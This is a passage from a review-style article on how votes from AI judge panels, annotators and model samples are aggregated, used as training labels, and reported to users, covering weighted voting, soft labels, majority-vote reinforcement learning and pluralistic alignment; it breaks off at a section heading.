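Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues put more weight on recall, which is the share of posts given a label by the human majority that the models' majority gave the same label. Recall was 49% for satire and 85% for speculation. The higher figure doesn't show that the models were better at identifying speculation, because they applied that label to between 33% and 59% of all posts, and using a label that freely tends to raise recall.

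A poor match with the human majority doesn't show that the models were wrong. If two people hardly agree on what counts as satire, three other workers might well have produced a different majority. Workers further to the right were also more likely to call a post hate speech, and use of the label "speculation" varied with ideology more than use of any other label. These effects were small, and only 3 of the 34 workers were Republicans, but they mean that the supposedly correct label depends partly on who was asked. The majority vote also hides disagreement among the workers, since a post that two out of three called hate speech gets the same label as one that all three did.

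### Same qualities, different winner

Models on a panel can also disagree because they favor different qualities in an answer. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to compare pairs of replies to the same request, 50,013 pairs in all. Each model chose the better reply overall and judged which reply had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, empathy and factual accuracy.

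For a request about home workouts, 8 of 19 judges preferred reply A and 11 preferred reply B. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 whose judgments of insight stayed the same when the replies swapped places found A more insightful. The judges agreed on these two differences but not on which reply was better, which suggests that they disagreed about what matters in a workout plan, a question that can't be settled by looking up a fact.

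The winner of such a close vote also depends on which models are on the panel. Replacing two of the eleven judges that preferred B with models that preferred A would have made A the winner, 10 to 9.

Across the whole collection, two judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the qualities compared. When they chose the same winner, they agreed on 91.9%. To estimate how much each quality mattered to a judge, Cao and colleagues fitted the formula

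Pr(judge prefers A) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here dᵢ is positive if the judge finds more of quality i in reply A and negative if it finds more in B, wᵢ is the weight of that quality, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the total into a probability. Each judge's weights were nearly the same when estimated from different halves of the data, but they differed considerably between judges, even within one company. Google's Gemma 4 31B gives more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while its Gemma 3 27B gives more weight to empathy than to correctness. The weights describe the judges' choices, and a model may not compute anything like this sum internally.

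The 85.9% figure somewhat overstates the judges' agreement. It covers only the comparisons in which both judges gave a definite answer and kept it after the replies swapped places, about 22% of those possible. If "no clear difference" also counts as an answer, judges agree slightly less about qualities than about winners. Agreement also varies by quality. Judges who chose different winners agreed 91.5% of the time about which reply was more harmful but only 64.2% of the time about which was more factually accurate, so some split votes do come from disagreement over facts.

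Panels split fairly often on this kind of task. In 23% of the pairs, at least a third of the judges who chose a winner preferred the losing reply. The share was 8% for RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and 43% for IF-RewardBench, which tests how well judges can tell whether a reply follows instructions. Whether a reply follows instructions is much easier to check than whether a workout plan is insightful, so a split panel doesn't reliably show that a question is a matter of values.

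### What better weighting can repair

On factual questions, equal votes waste information when some models are more accurate than others or when several share the same errors. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, work out the best weights for models whose errors are independent. With K possible answers, a model that is right with probability x should get the weight

w = ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

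On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The stronger model therefore outvotes five of the weaker ones but not six. If all the voters are equally accurate, as repeated samples from one model are, the weights are equal and an ordinary majority vote is the best rule.

Accuracy is hard to measure without an answer key, so Ai and colleagues estimate it from how often the models agree. With four strong models, weighting votes by these estimates raised accuracy over a plain majority vote from 72.2% to 73.7% on comparisons of chatbot replies and from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The largest gain, from 17% to 25%, was on MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option.

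Correlation-aware voting deals with models that repeat one another. Suppose two near-copies of one model answer A and an unrelated, equally accurate model answers B. A majority vote gives A the win by 2 to 1, although the copies amount to little more than one vote and the evidence is close to even. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for every pair of judges. The log-odds that the correct label is "yes" become

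b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ

where Jⱼ is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise, b₀ is a constant, aⱼ is the weight of that judge's vote, and bⱼₖ is a correction that applies when judges j and k both vote yes. The method learns these numbers from the votes alone. With six judges, it raised accuracy from 80% to 90% at deciding whether a passage answers a question, and from 60% to 68% at spotting faulty summaries.

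In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to remove the influences that judges share, such as a tendency to give higher scores to longer, more formal or more technical-looking answers. The method looks for patterns that move many judges' scores together, then treats the strongest pattern as true quality and the others as biases. On 12 benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8%.

Kohli's results are less encouraging. Weighting the nine judges by their accuracy, with access to correct answers, raised the panel's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weighting them by how their errors correlate raised the score on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on one of the language datasets from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli expects CARE to meet the same limit but didn't test it. The studies used different tasks and judges, which may explain some of the difference in results. A weighted vote also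 can't pick an answer that no judge gave, so it could not have corrected the 51 items that all nine models missed.

### When a different value counts as an error

All of these methods assume that each item has one correct label and that the votes are imperfect evidence of it. Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested theirs on whether online comments are toxic, where that assumption is doubtful. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its human raters had said so, and they deliberately drew half of their 4,000 comments from those that between a quarter and three quarters of raters had called toxic. Accuracy rose from 69% to 79%, which means the method got better at predicting whether at least half of the raters would call a comment toxic. A comment that 49% of people find toxic gets the opposite label from one that 51% find toxic, and the labels don't show how divided the raters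 were.

Weighting can suppress a minority view more than an ordinary majority vote does. One of the methods in *Beyond Majority Voting* estimates a model's accuracy as the share of questions on which it agrees with the group's answer. Suppose a panel of nine models answers two-way moral questions, and most of them put personal autonomy first. One model puts loyalty to family first, so it agrees with the group only 55% of the time. The method treats this model as 55% accurate and gives it a weight of 0.20, less than a tenth of the 2.20 given to a model that agrees 90% of the time. The dissenting model loses nearly all its influence because its priorities are unusual, whether or not it has made a mistake. In an ordinary majority vote, it would have had one of nine equal votes.

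CARE could go wrong in a similar way. If the strongest pattern in the judges' scores reflects a value that most of them share, the method will treat that value as quality and competing values as biases to remove. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when the strongest pattern may not be quality. That works if the raters know the right answer, but on a value question it lets whoever rated the examples decide.

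*JudgeProfile* makes that decision easier to see. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's assessments of the 87 qualities and refitted only the weights to bring the overall choices closer to a chosen set of reference labels. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. The best-fitting weights depended on the dataset, since longer replies tended to win in one and lose in another. Somebody still has to choose the standard, but they can state it openly and apply more than one. For the workout question, a system could report that B wins for readers who want specifics and A for readers who want insight, which is more useful to them than a count of 11 to 8.

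## Experiments that use votes as training labels

A training label is the answer that training treats as correct. When a vote supplies the label, the result affects every later reply from the model. Whether the model still gives the losing answer depends on what the label records.

### Hard and soft labels

A hard label records only the winning answer, while a soft label records each answer's share of the votes. If 52 of 100 votes on a contested question go to A and 48 go to B, the soft label is 0.52 for A and 0.48 for B. The hard label is "A", just as it would be after a vote of 100 to 0, so the model gets the same training signal from both votes.

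Training usually measures a model's error with the cross-entropy loss. If t is the label's share for A and q is the model's probability of answering A, the loss is

−t ln q − (1 − t) ln(1 − q)

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. With the hard label, t is 1 and the loss is −ln q, which falls as q rises to 1. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when q is 0.52.

| Model's probability of answering A | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
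|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 2.22 |

After full training on the hard label, the model answers A almost every time, and fifteen samples split 15 to 0. After full training on the soft label, it answers A in 52% of samples and B in 48%. A single reply from the second model still takes one side, and a majority vote over its samples would again hide the 48%. But the model retains the 52/48 split, so a developer could report it.

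Training on all hundred votes separately has the same effect as training on the soft label. Each vote for A adds −ln q to the loss and each vote for B adds −ln(1 − q), so the average loss per vote equals the soft-label loss.

Real training rarely goes this far, because developers stop early and a model that sees similar questions with opposite hard labels may stay unsure about both. Even so, a hard label always pushes the model towards certainty, whereas a soft label makes the model less certain once its confidence exceeds the probability given in the label.

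### Rewarding agreement with the majority

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. On maths problems, the scores normally come from an answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the key with a vote, in a method called test-time reinforcement learning. The program samples 64 answers to a question and takes the most common one as the label. Answers that match the label score 1 and the rest score 0. The program adjusts the model using 32 of the answers, then repeats the process with the adjusted model.

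Training on majority-vote labels worked well on mathematics. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 competition problems, although it fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science. On another set of competition problems, single answers from a smaller trained model beat the original model's 16-sample majority vote by more than 20 points. The labels improve during training because the model producing the votes improves too.

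A model trained this way can learn even from wrong labels. Early in training on AIME, the majority vote was right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the scores were correct. The original model's wrong answers were scattered, and its most common answer made up only 16.6% of the samples, so most wrong answers didn't match the wrong label and correctly scored 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". It can't happen on a question with only two answers, because a wrong label then gives every sample the wrong score.

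Zuo and colleagues didn't test value questions. If a model started with a 52% chance of answering A to such a question and a 48% chance of answering B, A would win a vote over 64 samples about 62% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Training on the winning answer, whether A or B, would make the model more likely to give it, which would improve that answer's chances in the next vote.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out how this process ends. In the simplest version of their update rule, a vote between two answers moves the gap between the answers' scores towards the winner by

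2ηf(1 − f)

where f is the winner's share of the votes and η is the step size, which sets how far each update moves the model. With eight samples, a 5 to 3 vote moves the gap by 0.47η and a 7 to 1 vote moves it by only 0.22η. A narrow win therefore changes the model more than a wide one does.

When votes are used as training labels, one answer eventually takes a permanent lead. Hwang and colleagues trained three small models on multiple-choice exam questions and counted a question as decided once an answer reached a probability of 95%. They kept training on 1,792 decided questions, and no other answer overtook the winner. The answer that leads at the start doesn't always win, because a few early votes can go the other way by chance. For a two-answer question that starts at 52% to 48%, with eight samples per vote and a typical step size from their experiments, their formula gives the trailing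 answer about a 30% chance of becoming permanent. Two developers who trained the same model in the same way would then end up with opposite answers about 42% of the time. A step size one fifth as large would cut the trailing answer's chance to about 12%.

Other questions in the training set can also affect the result. When Hwang and colleagues trained a model on 64 questions together, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when they trained on each question separately. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Peize Ding, 2026) describes a more extreme failure, in which reasoning improves at first under training on majority votes but then collapses, often until the model gives the same answer to every problem. The collapse appeared only when training used many problems, and it grew with the original model's uncertainty. Training on many value questions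 that split the model's answers almost evenly would seem to risk the same collapse.

Even without a collapse, the trained model would give a misleading picture of the question. Training would have nearly eliminated the 48% minority, so almost all of the model's samples would agree and publishing the vote count would no longer help a reader.

### When people supply the votes

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested different ways of combining the human ratings that developers use to make models safer. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five replies to prompts about gender. The replies came from a model without safety training, and many were offensive. Raters marked on a five-point scale how much they agreed that a reply was toxic, meaning rude,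 disrespectful, threatening or an attack on a group. About three people rated each reply, and their ratings differed on 85% of the replies.

The researchers made five versions of the toxicity ratings and used each to train seven models. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' replies for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1.

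| How the researchers handled disagreement | Average fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each reply | 0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Took one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Part of that advantage may come from having more data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 replies. Ali and colleagues report no attempt to match the sizes of the five datasets. But size can't explain all of the advantage, because averaging also leaves one label per reply and did nearly as well as keeping every rating.

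Majority voting was also unusually prone to ties in this study, because two raters who disagree have no majority and three raters can choose three different points on a five-point scale. The study broke these ties at random, which may be why the majority rating worked only slightly better than one rater's. A vote with two options and many raters would lose less information to random tie-breaking, but reducing the ratings to two options also loses information. When Ali and colleagues kept every rating but converted the five-point scale to "agree" or "disagree", toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242.

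The study measured how toxic the models were and did not test whether they told users that people disagree. A model could score perfectly while politely giving only one side of every contested question. The result is still evidence against treating minority ratings as noise, since discarding noise should have improved the training.

In all five versions, each reply has its own rating. Developers also ask raters to choose the best of several replies, which discards replies that most people would accept. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians about replies to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three raters judged three replies to each prompt and could accept any number of the replies. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two replies were each accepted by two or more raters. Keeping only the most accepted reply to those prompts would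 have discarded another with majority support.

One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three raters accepted a reply with practical advice. Two also accepted a reply that weighed moral principles against the user's career, so that reply had majority support but would have lost to the first. Across the study, a majority accepted the third reply in each set on 73 prompts, but it was the top choice on only 14.

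The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily the raters accepted replies. They approved 625 of 963, or 65%. If every rating had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of approval, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The figure therefore doesn't show that the replies appealed to people with different values, although some of the raters' written reasons suggest that they did. Chua and colleagues didn't train a model, and 20 people can't represent Malaysia. Their study shows that a majority can approve more than one reply to the same prompt, which a label naming a single winner can't record.

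### When models supply the votes

Human ratings are expensive, so developers often ask a model which of two replies is better and train on its choice. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, was an influential early example. It used a model guided by written principles, instead of human labels, to judge which replies were less harmful. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models at least as good as models trained on human judgments of harm.

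The judging model treated each comparison as a multiple-choice question. A model computes a probability for each option, so it can supply a soft label as easily as a hard one. But a label of 0.52 from one model measures that model's uncertainty, not how many people would disagree. Someone also has to choose the principles, and Ali and colleagues object that fixing them in advance bypasses human disagreement.

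Models seem to take sides more readily when they judge than when they answer. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions on which people are likely to disagree, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. When the models answered directly and could call a question debatable, they were fairly neutral. When they judged a written case for each side and could declare a tie, they were much more likely to pick a winner. Some of those choices may reflect the quality of the writing, since the researchers found that judges prioritized reasoning and presentation, but a training label records a win for one side whatever the reason.

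A panel of models may not restore the disagreement. In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues used about 10,000 pairs of chatbot replies, and human annotators had disagreed on 39% of them. They also used a version in which four leading models from different companies had rated the replies. They wanted 200 pairs with high disagreement from each version for their tests, but found only 115 in the version rated by models. Because this is a count rather than a rate, it doesn't show the size of the gap between models and people, but it fits the earlier finding that models agree with one another far more than people do.

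### Training a model to express disagreement

Pan and colleagues changed DPO to accept soft labels. Their loss for a pair of replies is

−μ ln σ(Δ) − (1 − μ) ln σ(−Δ)

where μ is the strength of the raters' preference for the first reply, from 0 to 1. Δ measures how far training has moved the model towards that reply, compared with where it started, and σ is again the logistic function. Ordinary DPO sets μ to 1, so a larger Δ always lowers the loss. At μ = 0.52, the loss is lowest when Δ is 0.08, which is almost no movement. A soft label near one half therefore tells the model to stay roughly as it was, and a model that already strongly favoured one reply would keep doing so.

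They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the human-rated pairs and tested it on 200 pairs with high agreement and 200 with high disagreement. On the high-disagreement pairs, they measured how far the model's probability of preferring one reply was from 50%.

| Training | Correct on pairs with high agreement | Average distance from 50% on contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 8 points |
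| DPO with majority labels | 79.5% | 10 points |
| SimPO with majority labels | 89.5% | 40 points |
| FGD-Align with soft labels | 90.0% | 8 points |

Majority labels did much more damage with SimPO than with ordinary DPO, which hardly made the model more certain about contested pairs. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point. On prompts that divided the annotators, the SimPO model's replies were nearly identical to one another, while the FGD-Align model's were more varied than the original model's.

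FGD-Align improved results on both kinds of pair, so soft labels need not make a model worse at clear cases. But softness alone doesn't explain the gain, because accuracy on the high-agreement pairs was only 71% to 74% when the researchers applied the same amount of doubt to every pair. FGD-Align also gives little weight to annotators who are far from the group's central view. With four annotators, the one furthest from it gets about 7% of the weight instead of 25%, so even these soft labels can understate a minority view.

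*Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* describes a method that makes a model tell the user that people disagree, which none of the above does. For each text, the model gives a label such as "offensive", explains why people might disagree, and states a confidence between 0.5 and 1. Part of the reward depends on how closely that confidence matches the annotators' split. If 52% of annotators called a text offensive, answering "offensive" with a confidence of 0.52 earns the full 1 for this part, and a confidence of 1 earns 0.52.

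In the first stage of training, the method gives the majority label almost no weight when annotators split 52 to 48, and it gives the explanation of the disagreement more weight than it would for a unanimous text. In tests on sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, the trained models' stated confidence matched human disagreement better, and they remained about as good at predicting the majority label. Each task had two labels and three to six annotators per text. Advice about a partner's messages would be harder, because the user has asked what to do and the model has no list of labels to choose from.

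### The case for hard labels

On many tasks, the minority votes are mistakes. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. A model trained on soft labels made from the same votes would learn to give the wrong answer in about a fifth of its samples. Majority labels remove about half of those errors, which helps explain why TTRL did almost as well on one mathematics benchmark as training on the correct answers.

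Training on wrong majority answers may do little harm when their errors are unrelated. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), as summarised in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, explains that each update combines many questions, so errors that push the model in different directions cancel out. A bias that runs through many value questions, such as putting autonomy first, would push the model in the same direction each time and wouldn't cancel out.

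Hard labels are also simpler because they need only one stored answer per question and work with standard training software. Good soft labels need many raters. Three raters drawn from a public split 52 to 48 will all agree about 25% of the time, and the soft label will then be as one-sided as a hard one.

Hard labels also keep a model's answers consistent. A model that has learned a 52% soft label gives different users different answers to the same question, as lottery voting does. That would be arbitrary in a system that removes offensive comments. A chatbot can be consistent without choosing a side if its developer trains it to describe both views in every reply.

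A developer can also use hard labels only where the vote is clear. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak, and rewards an answer only if it meets a strict standard of consensus. *RESTRAIN* (2025) gives some weight to every answer the model produces and less weight to questions on which its samples disagree. This made training on mathematics and science more stable. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a majority label discards everything else in the samples, including less common correct answers.

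These methods would keep training from making the model more certain on a value question where its own samples split 52 to 48, but not on one where people are divided and the model isn't. Many of STAR's evenly split questions were of the second kind. The model's samples would agree enough on these questions to pass a strict consensus test, and training would then make the model even more certain of its answers.

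## Proposals and tests for showing disagreement instead of a winner

A system that has sampled a model fifteen times has fifteen verdicts and the reasons for them, so it could show much more than the winner. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who try to design AI systems for people with different values, have proposed several alternatives. They have also measured how many of people's views appear in a typical reply.

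### Three kinds of pluralism

The usual vocabulary comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The reasonable answers to a question together form its Overton window, a term political scientists use for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A model can then be pluralistic in three ways:

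- Overton pluralism: the reply covers every answer in the question's Overton window.
- Steerable pluralism: when someone names a perspective, such as a school of philosophy or a particular culture, the model answers faithfully from it.
- Distributional pluralism: the model is as likely to give each answer as a stated group of people is.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate three kinds of pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Overton pluralism requires the reply to cover broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change. Steerable pluralism requires the model to put people with limited mobility first if the user asks it to. If residents split 50, 30 and 20 percent over the three options, distributional pluralism requires the model's sampled answers to split in the same proportions. A model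 can pass one of these tests and fail another, for instance if it describes all three options well but always chooses the same one.

Majority voting works against Overton and distributional pluralism. A reply that contains only the winning answer leaves out the rest of the Overton window. Voting also distorts a distribution that was already right. If the public splits 53 to 47 on a question and a model samples answers at the same rates, a vote over 1,001 samples returns the more common answer about 97% of the time. Voting can leave steerable pluralism intact, but a user who doesn't know there is another side has no reason to ask for it.

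Distributional pluralism also needs a stated population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a general product like ChatGPT should match. Matching a whole population may not be enough. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group prefer option A. A model that answers for each group gives 20% for the first and 80% for the second. Its overall figure of 50% matches the population, but its figure for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

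### Six ways to report an 8 to 7 vote

The table gives six rules for turning the 8 to 7 vote on reading a partner's messages into a reply.

| Output rule | What the user might read |
|---|---|
| Winner only | It is wrong. |
| Winner with counts | It is wrong, according to eight of this model's fifteen answers. The other seven disagreed. |
| Both views with reasons | Reading them breaches your partner's privacy, and you could still ask directly. But the suspected deception may be the more serious breach, and your health may be at stake. |
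| Abstention below a threshold | The answers were too evenly divided to give a verdict. |
| An answer drawn in proportion to the votes | "It is wrong" with a chance of 8 in 15, or "It is not wrong" with a chance of 7 in 15. |
| A statement no large minority would block | Ask your partner first. Reading the messages is hard to justify unless you face a serious risk that asking can't resolve. |

A user who sees only the winning answer learns which side was ahead in one vote. That is enough for arithmetic when the model is usually right, but on contested value questions it hides how close the vote was and all of the opposing reasons.

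Adding the counts takes one more sentence and shows the user that the verdict was close. But the user still doesn't learn why the answers differed, so they can't judge which side's reasons fit their own relationship. Offering only two options may also have created the division.

A more serious danger is that readers may mistake the model's split for public opinion. "53% say it is wrong" looks like a poll result, although one model produced all fifteen answers. On STAR's evenly split scenarios, reporting the model's answers this way would usually have shown near-unanimity. Writing "eight of fifteen answers from one AI model" at least makes clear where the answers came from.

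### Both views, and the problem of false balance

A reply that gives both views with their reasons is a small-scale version of Overton pluralism. Someone deciding whether to read their partner's messages can compare the arguments with what they know about their partner. They no longer learn which answer the model gave more often, but that may not matter much for this kind of decision.

The standard objection is false balance, in which a reply presents an established fact and a mistake as two respectable opinions. A system can't detect this from a close vote. The samples that split five to five over the energy stored in a flashlight's battery would produce a reply with two sides, one of them wrong. Sorensen and colleagues' distinction between correct and reasonable answers is meant to prevent this, since a question with a correct answer needs only that answer. But somebody has to apply the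 distinction before the system writes the reply, and Sorensen and colleagues accept that a badly drawn Overton window would lead to false balance.

They suggest stating how much support each answer has, and add that the models of 2024 were bad at this. By their definition, support can mean either evidence for an answer or people who hold it, and a reply should distinguish the two because a popular belief may have little evidence behind it. On the messages question, a system could check the factual parts, such as how often suspicions like this turn out to be right, and give both sides only on what the facts don't settle.

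Answers that present both sides may also describe each one in little depth, because models draw on a narrower set of values than people do. Sorensen and colleagues suggest prompting for varied samples and then training a model to combine them in one reply.

### Declining to answer below a threshold

A system can also withhold its verdict unless the winner gets enough votes. When it does, the user learns that the vote was close but gets no argument.

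The threshold matters a lot when there are few samples. The table shows how often a fifteen-sample vote produces a verdict for different underlying probabilities of the model's more common answer.

| Votes needed out of 15 | Chance 53% | Chance 70% | Chance 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 73% | over 99% |
| 12 | 4% | 30% | 94% |

When a model is almost evenly divided, a threshold of ten still produces a verdict in about a third of votes, and about three in ten of those verdicts are the model's less common answer. A threshold of twelve prevents nearly all of these verdicts, but most of the time it also prevents a verdict when the model clearly favors one answer, giving it 70% of the time. Drawing more samples makes both kinds of error rarer.

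Drawing more samples won't reveal disagreement among people if the samples agree with each other. A system that abstains unless at least twelve of fifteen samples agree would still pick a winner in most votes on the STAR scenarios that split people evenly. It would abstain mainly on questions that are hard for the model, including many mathematics questions.

Abstaining can also favour one side. A moderation system that can't decide about a comment leaves it up, which is what one side wanted. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda" because refusing endorses the status quo (OpenAI, 2025). When the vote falls below the threshold, a chatbot can still discuss the topic by giving both sides' reasons without a verdict, and a moderation system can send the case to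 a person.

### Drawing an answer at random

A system that picks its reply at random, weighted by the votes, works like lottery voting, so the minority answer still reaches its share of users. If the shares of the model's answers also match those of a stated population, the system is distributionally pluralistic.

Each user still sees one confident verdict and no sign of the other. Someone who asks twice has a 50% chance of getting contradictory answers, and may reasonably conclude that the system is unreliable. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model matching a population will also express its harmful opinions as often as the population does, unless the developer first excludes unreasonable answers. They consider randomness unsuitable where a system's behaviour needs tight control.

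Random answers make more sense for simulating a survey, where a researcher totals thousands of them, than for answering an individual reader. Telling that reader the answer is random would help. In one of OpenAI's examples of acceptable behaviour, a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, and it replies that it is flipping an imaginary coin and has landed on "yes", so the user knows the answer was picked at random.

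### A statement that no large minority would block

A system could instead look for a statement that people on both sides can accept. The best-known attempt is the Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. It takes the written opinions of a group's members and writes statements meant to capture their common ground. For each candidate statement, it samples 16 drafts from a language model, predicts how every member would rank them, and keeps the winner. The members themselves then rank four such candidates. Both rounds use the Schulze method, an elaborate form of majority voting over rankings.

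Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that this rule will override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average across their groups, but this does not guarantee such influence in any particular group. Chooi and colleagues propose using the proportional veto core, a test that the political economist Hervé Moulin devised in the early 1980s.

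The idea is that the size of a group determines how much it can veto. A coalition of 30% of the participants can block a statement if its members all prefer 70% of the available statements to it. A coalition of 60% needs to prefer only 40% of them. In general, a coalition that makes up a share t of the voters blocks a statement if its members all prefer to it a set of statements that makes up more than

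1 − t

of the pool. The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block. A minority can't impose its favourite this way, but it can get rid of the statements it likes least.

For example, suppose fifteen people split 8 to 7 on reading the partner's messages, with the majority thinking it wrong. The fifteen have to be people, or predictions about people, because model samples have no interests to protect. Of the ten statements in the pool, four condemn reading the messages outright, five permit it outright, and one advises asking first. Each side likes its own statements best and the other side's least.

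The seven are 47% of the group, so they can block a statement if they prefer more than 53% of the pool to it. They prefer six of the ten statements to any outright condemnation, so they block all four condemnations. The eight need more than 47%, and they prefer five of the ten to any outright permission, so they block all five permissions. The seven prefer only the five permissions (50%) to the compromise, which is the advice to ask first, and the eight prefer only the four condemnations (40%) to it. Neither group can block the compromise, so it is the only statement left.

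With only two statements in the pool, "wrong" and "not wrong", the core gives the same result as a majority vote, because the eight can block "not wrong" but the seven can't block "wrong". The rule needs intermediate statements to choose from, and on a question like whether a country should legalise euthanasia, there may be none that either side would accept.

The result also depends on the other statements in the pool. If the pool had five condemnations and four permissions instead, the seven would prefer only half of it to a condemnation, which is not enough to block one, while the eight could now block the compromise. Swapping one statement would therefore restore the majority's verdict. A language model normally writes the pool, so the kinds of statements it tends to write affect how much power each side has. Chooi and colleagues see an advantage in this. If a model writes 99 neutral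 summaries and one insult to a minority, any group larger than 1% that prefers the summaries can block the insult, whereas under the Schulze method a slight majority could make the insult win. But they accept that the pool must be one that voters would broadly find fair. When voters split evenly between two statements, the core keeps whichever one the model writes more often.

Chooi and colleagues tested voting rules on six political topics, using GPT-5 mini to play 100 voters of varied backgrounds and write 100 statements. Each rule saw only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers measured a chosen statement's distance from the core as the smallest share of voters they would have to subtract from every coalition so that none could block the statement. On abortion, this distance averaged 0.1% for a rule designed to find the core, 1.1% for the Schulze method, 6.1% for a statement picked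 at random and 8.7% for plurality voting. Random choice also did better than plurality on the other five topics.

Plurality voting counts only first choices, so it treats a statement that everyone else tolerates the same as one that everyone else detests. Votes over model samples are plurality votes, so they have the same weakness. Using simulated voters is a limitation because models tend to understate how much people disagree, but plurality also came last among the standard rules on collections of real rankings.

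Such a statement gives the user something most people could accept, without showing that anyone disagreed. This rule is therefore almost as opaque as printing the winner, unless the reply also includes an explanation of how the system arrived at the statement.

### How many views current replies cover

Most of these rules depend on models being able to express the views that people hold. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues measured this in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2026) with 1,208 people chosen to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant took three of 60 questions about politics, religion, work and family, wrote a short opinion on each, and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' replies represented that opinion. Participants also voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

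The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with distinct viewpoints. A reply covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented". The reply's coverage is

viewpoints covered / viewpoints found

and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. On gun control there were six viewpoints. A reply that represented only the call for stricter laws, which 61% of participants supported, and a mixed position with 5% support would score 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version of the score counts viewpoints by the number of people who hold them and would give the same reply about 0.66.

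The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 is full coverage. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.169, which implies that a typical question had roughly six viewpoints and that the models covered two or three of them. Their weighted scores averaged 0.48. Covering just the largest group on every question would have scored 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. The models therefore often failed to cover even the most common viewpoint.

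The score rose to 0.687 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight replies covered it. That gain is bigger than one would expect from the panel experiments, perhaps because models that reach the same verdict can still mention different considerations. Some of the gain is luck, since eight replies have eight chances to reach an average of 4.

The scores probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. People may give a balanced reply a 3 because half of it argues for the other side, even if it describes their own view accurately. The groups could also be very small, since about 60 people answered each question and a viewpoint with 5% support would rest on three of them. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2025 or earlier.

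Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared the scores with an earlier study in which people judged how politically slanted models were. The models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41), but with only seven models, this could easily be chance. Still, a bland centrist reply may seem unslanted because it offends nobody, even if it represents hardly anyone's views.

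### Training models to cover more views

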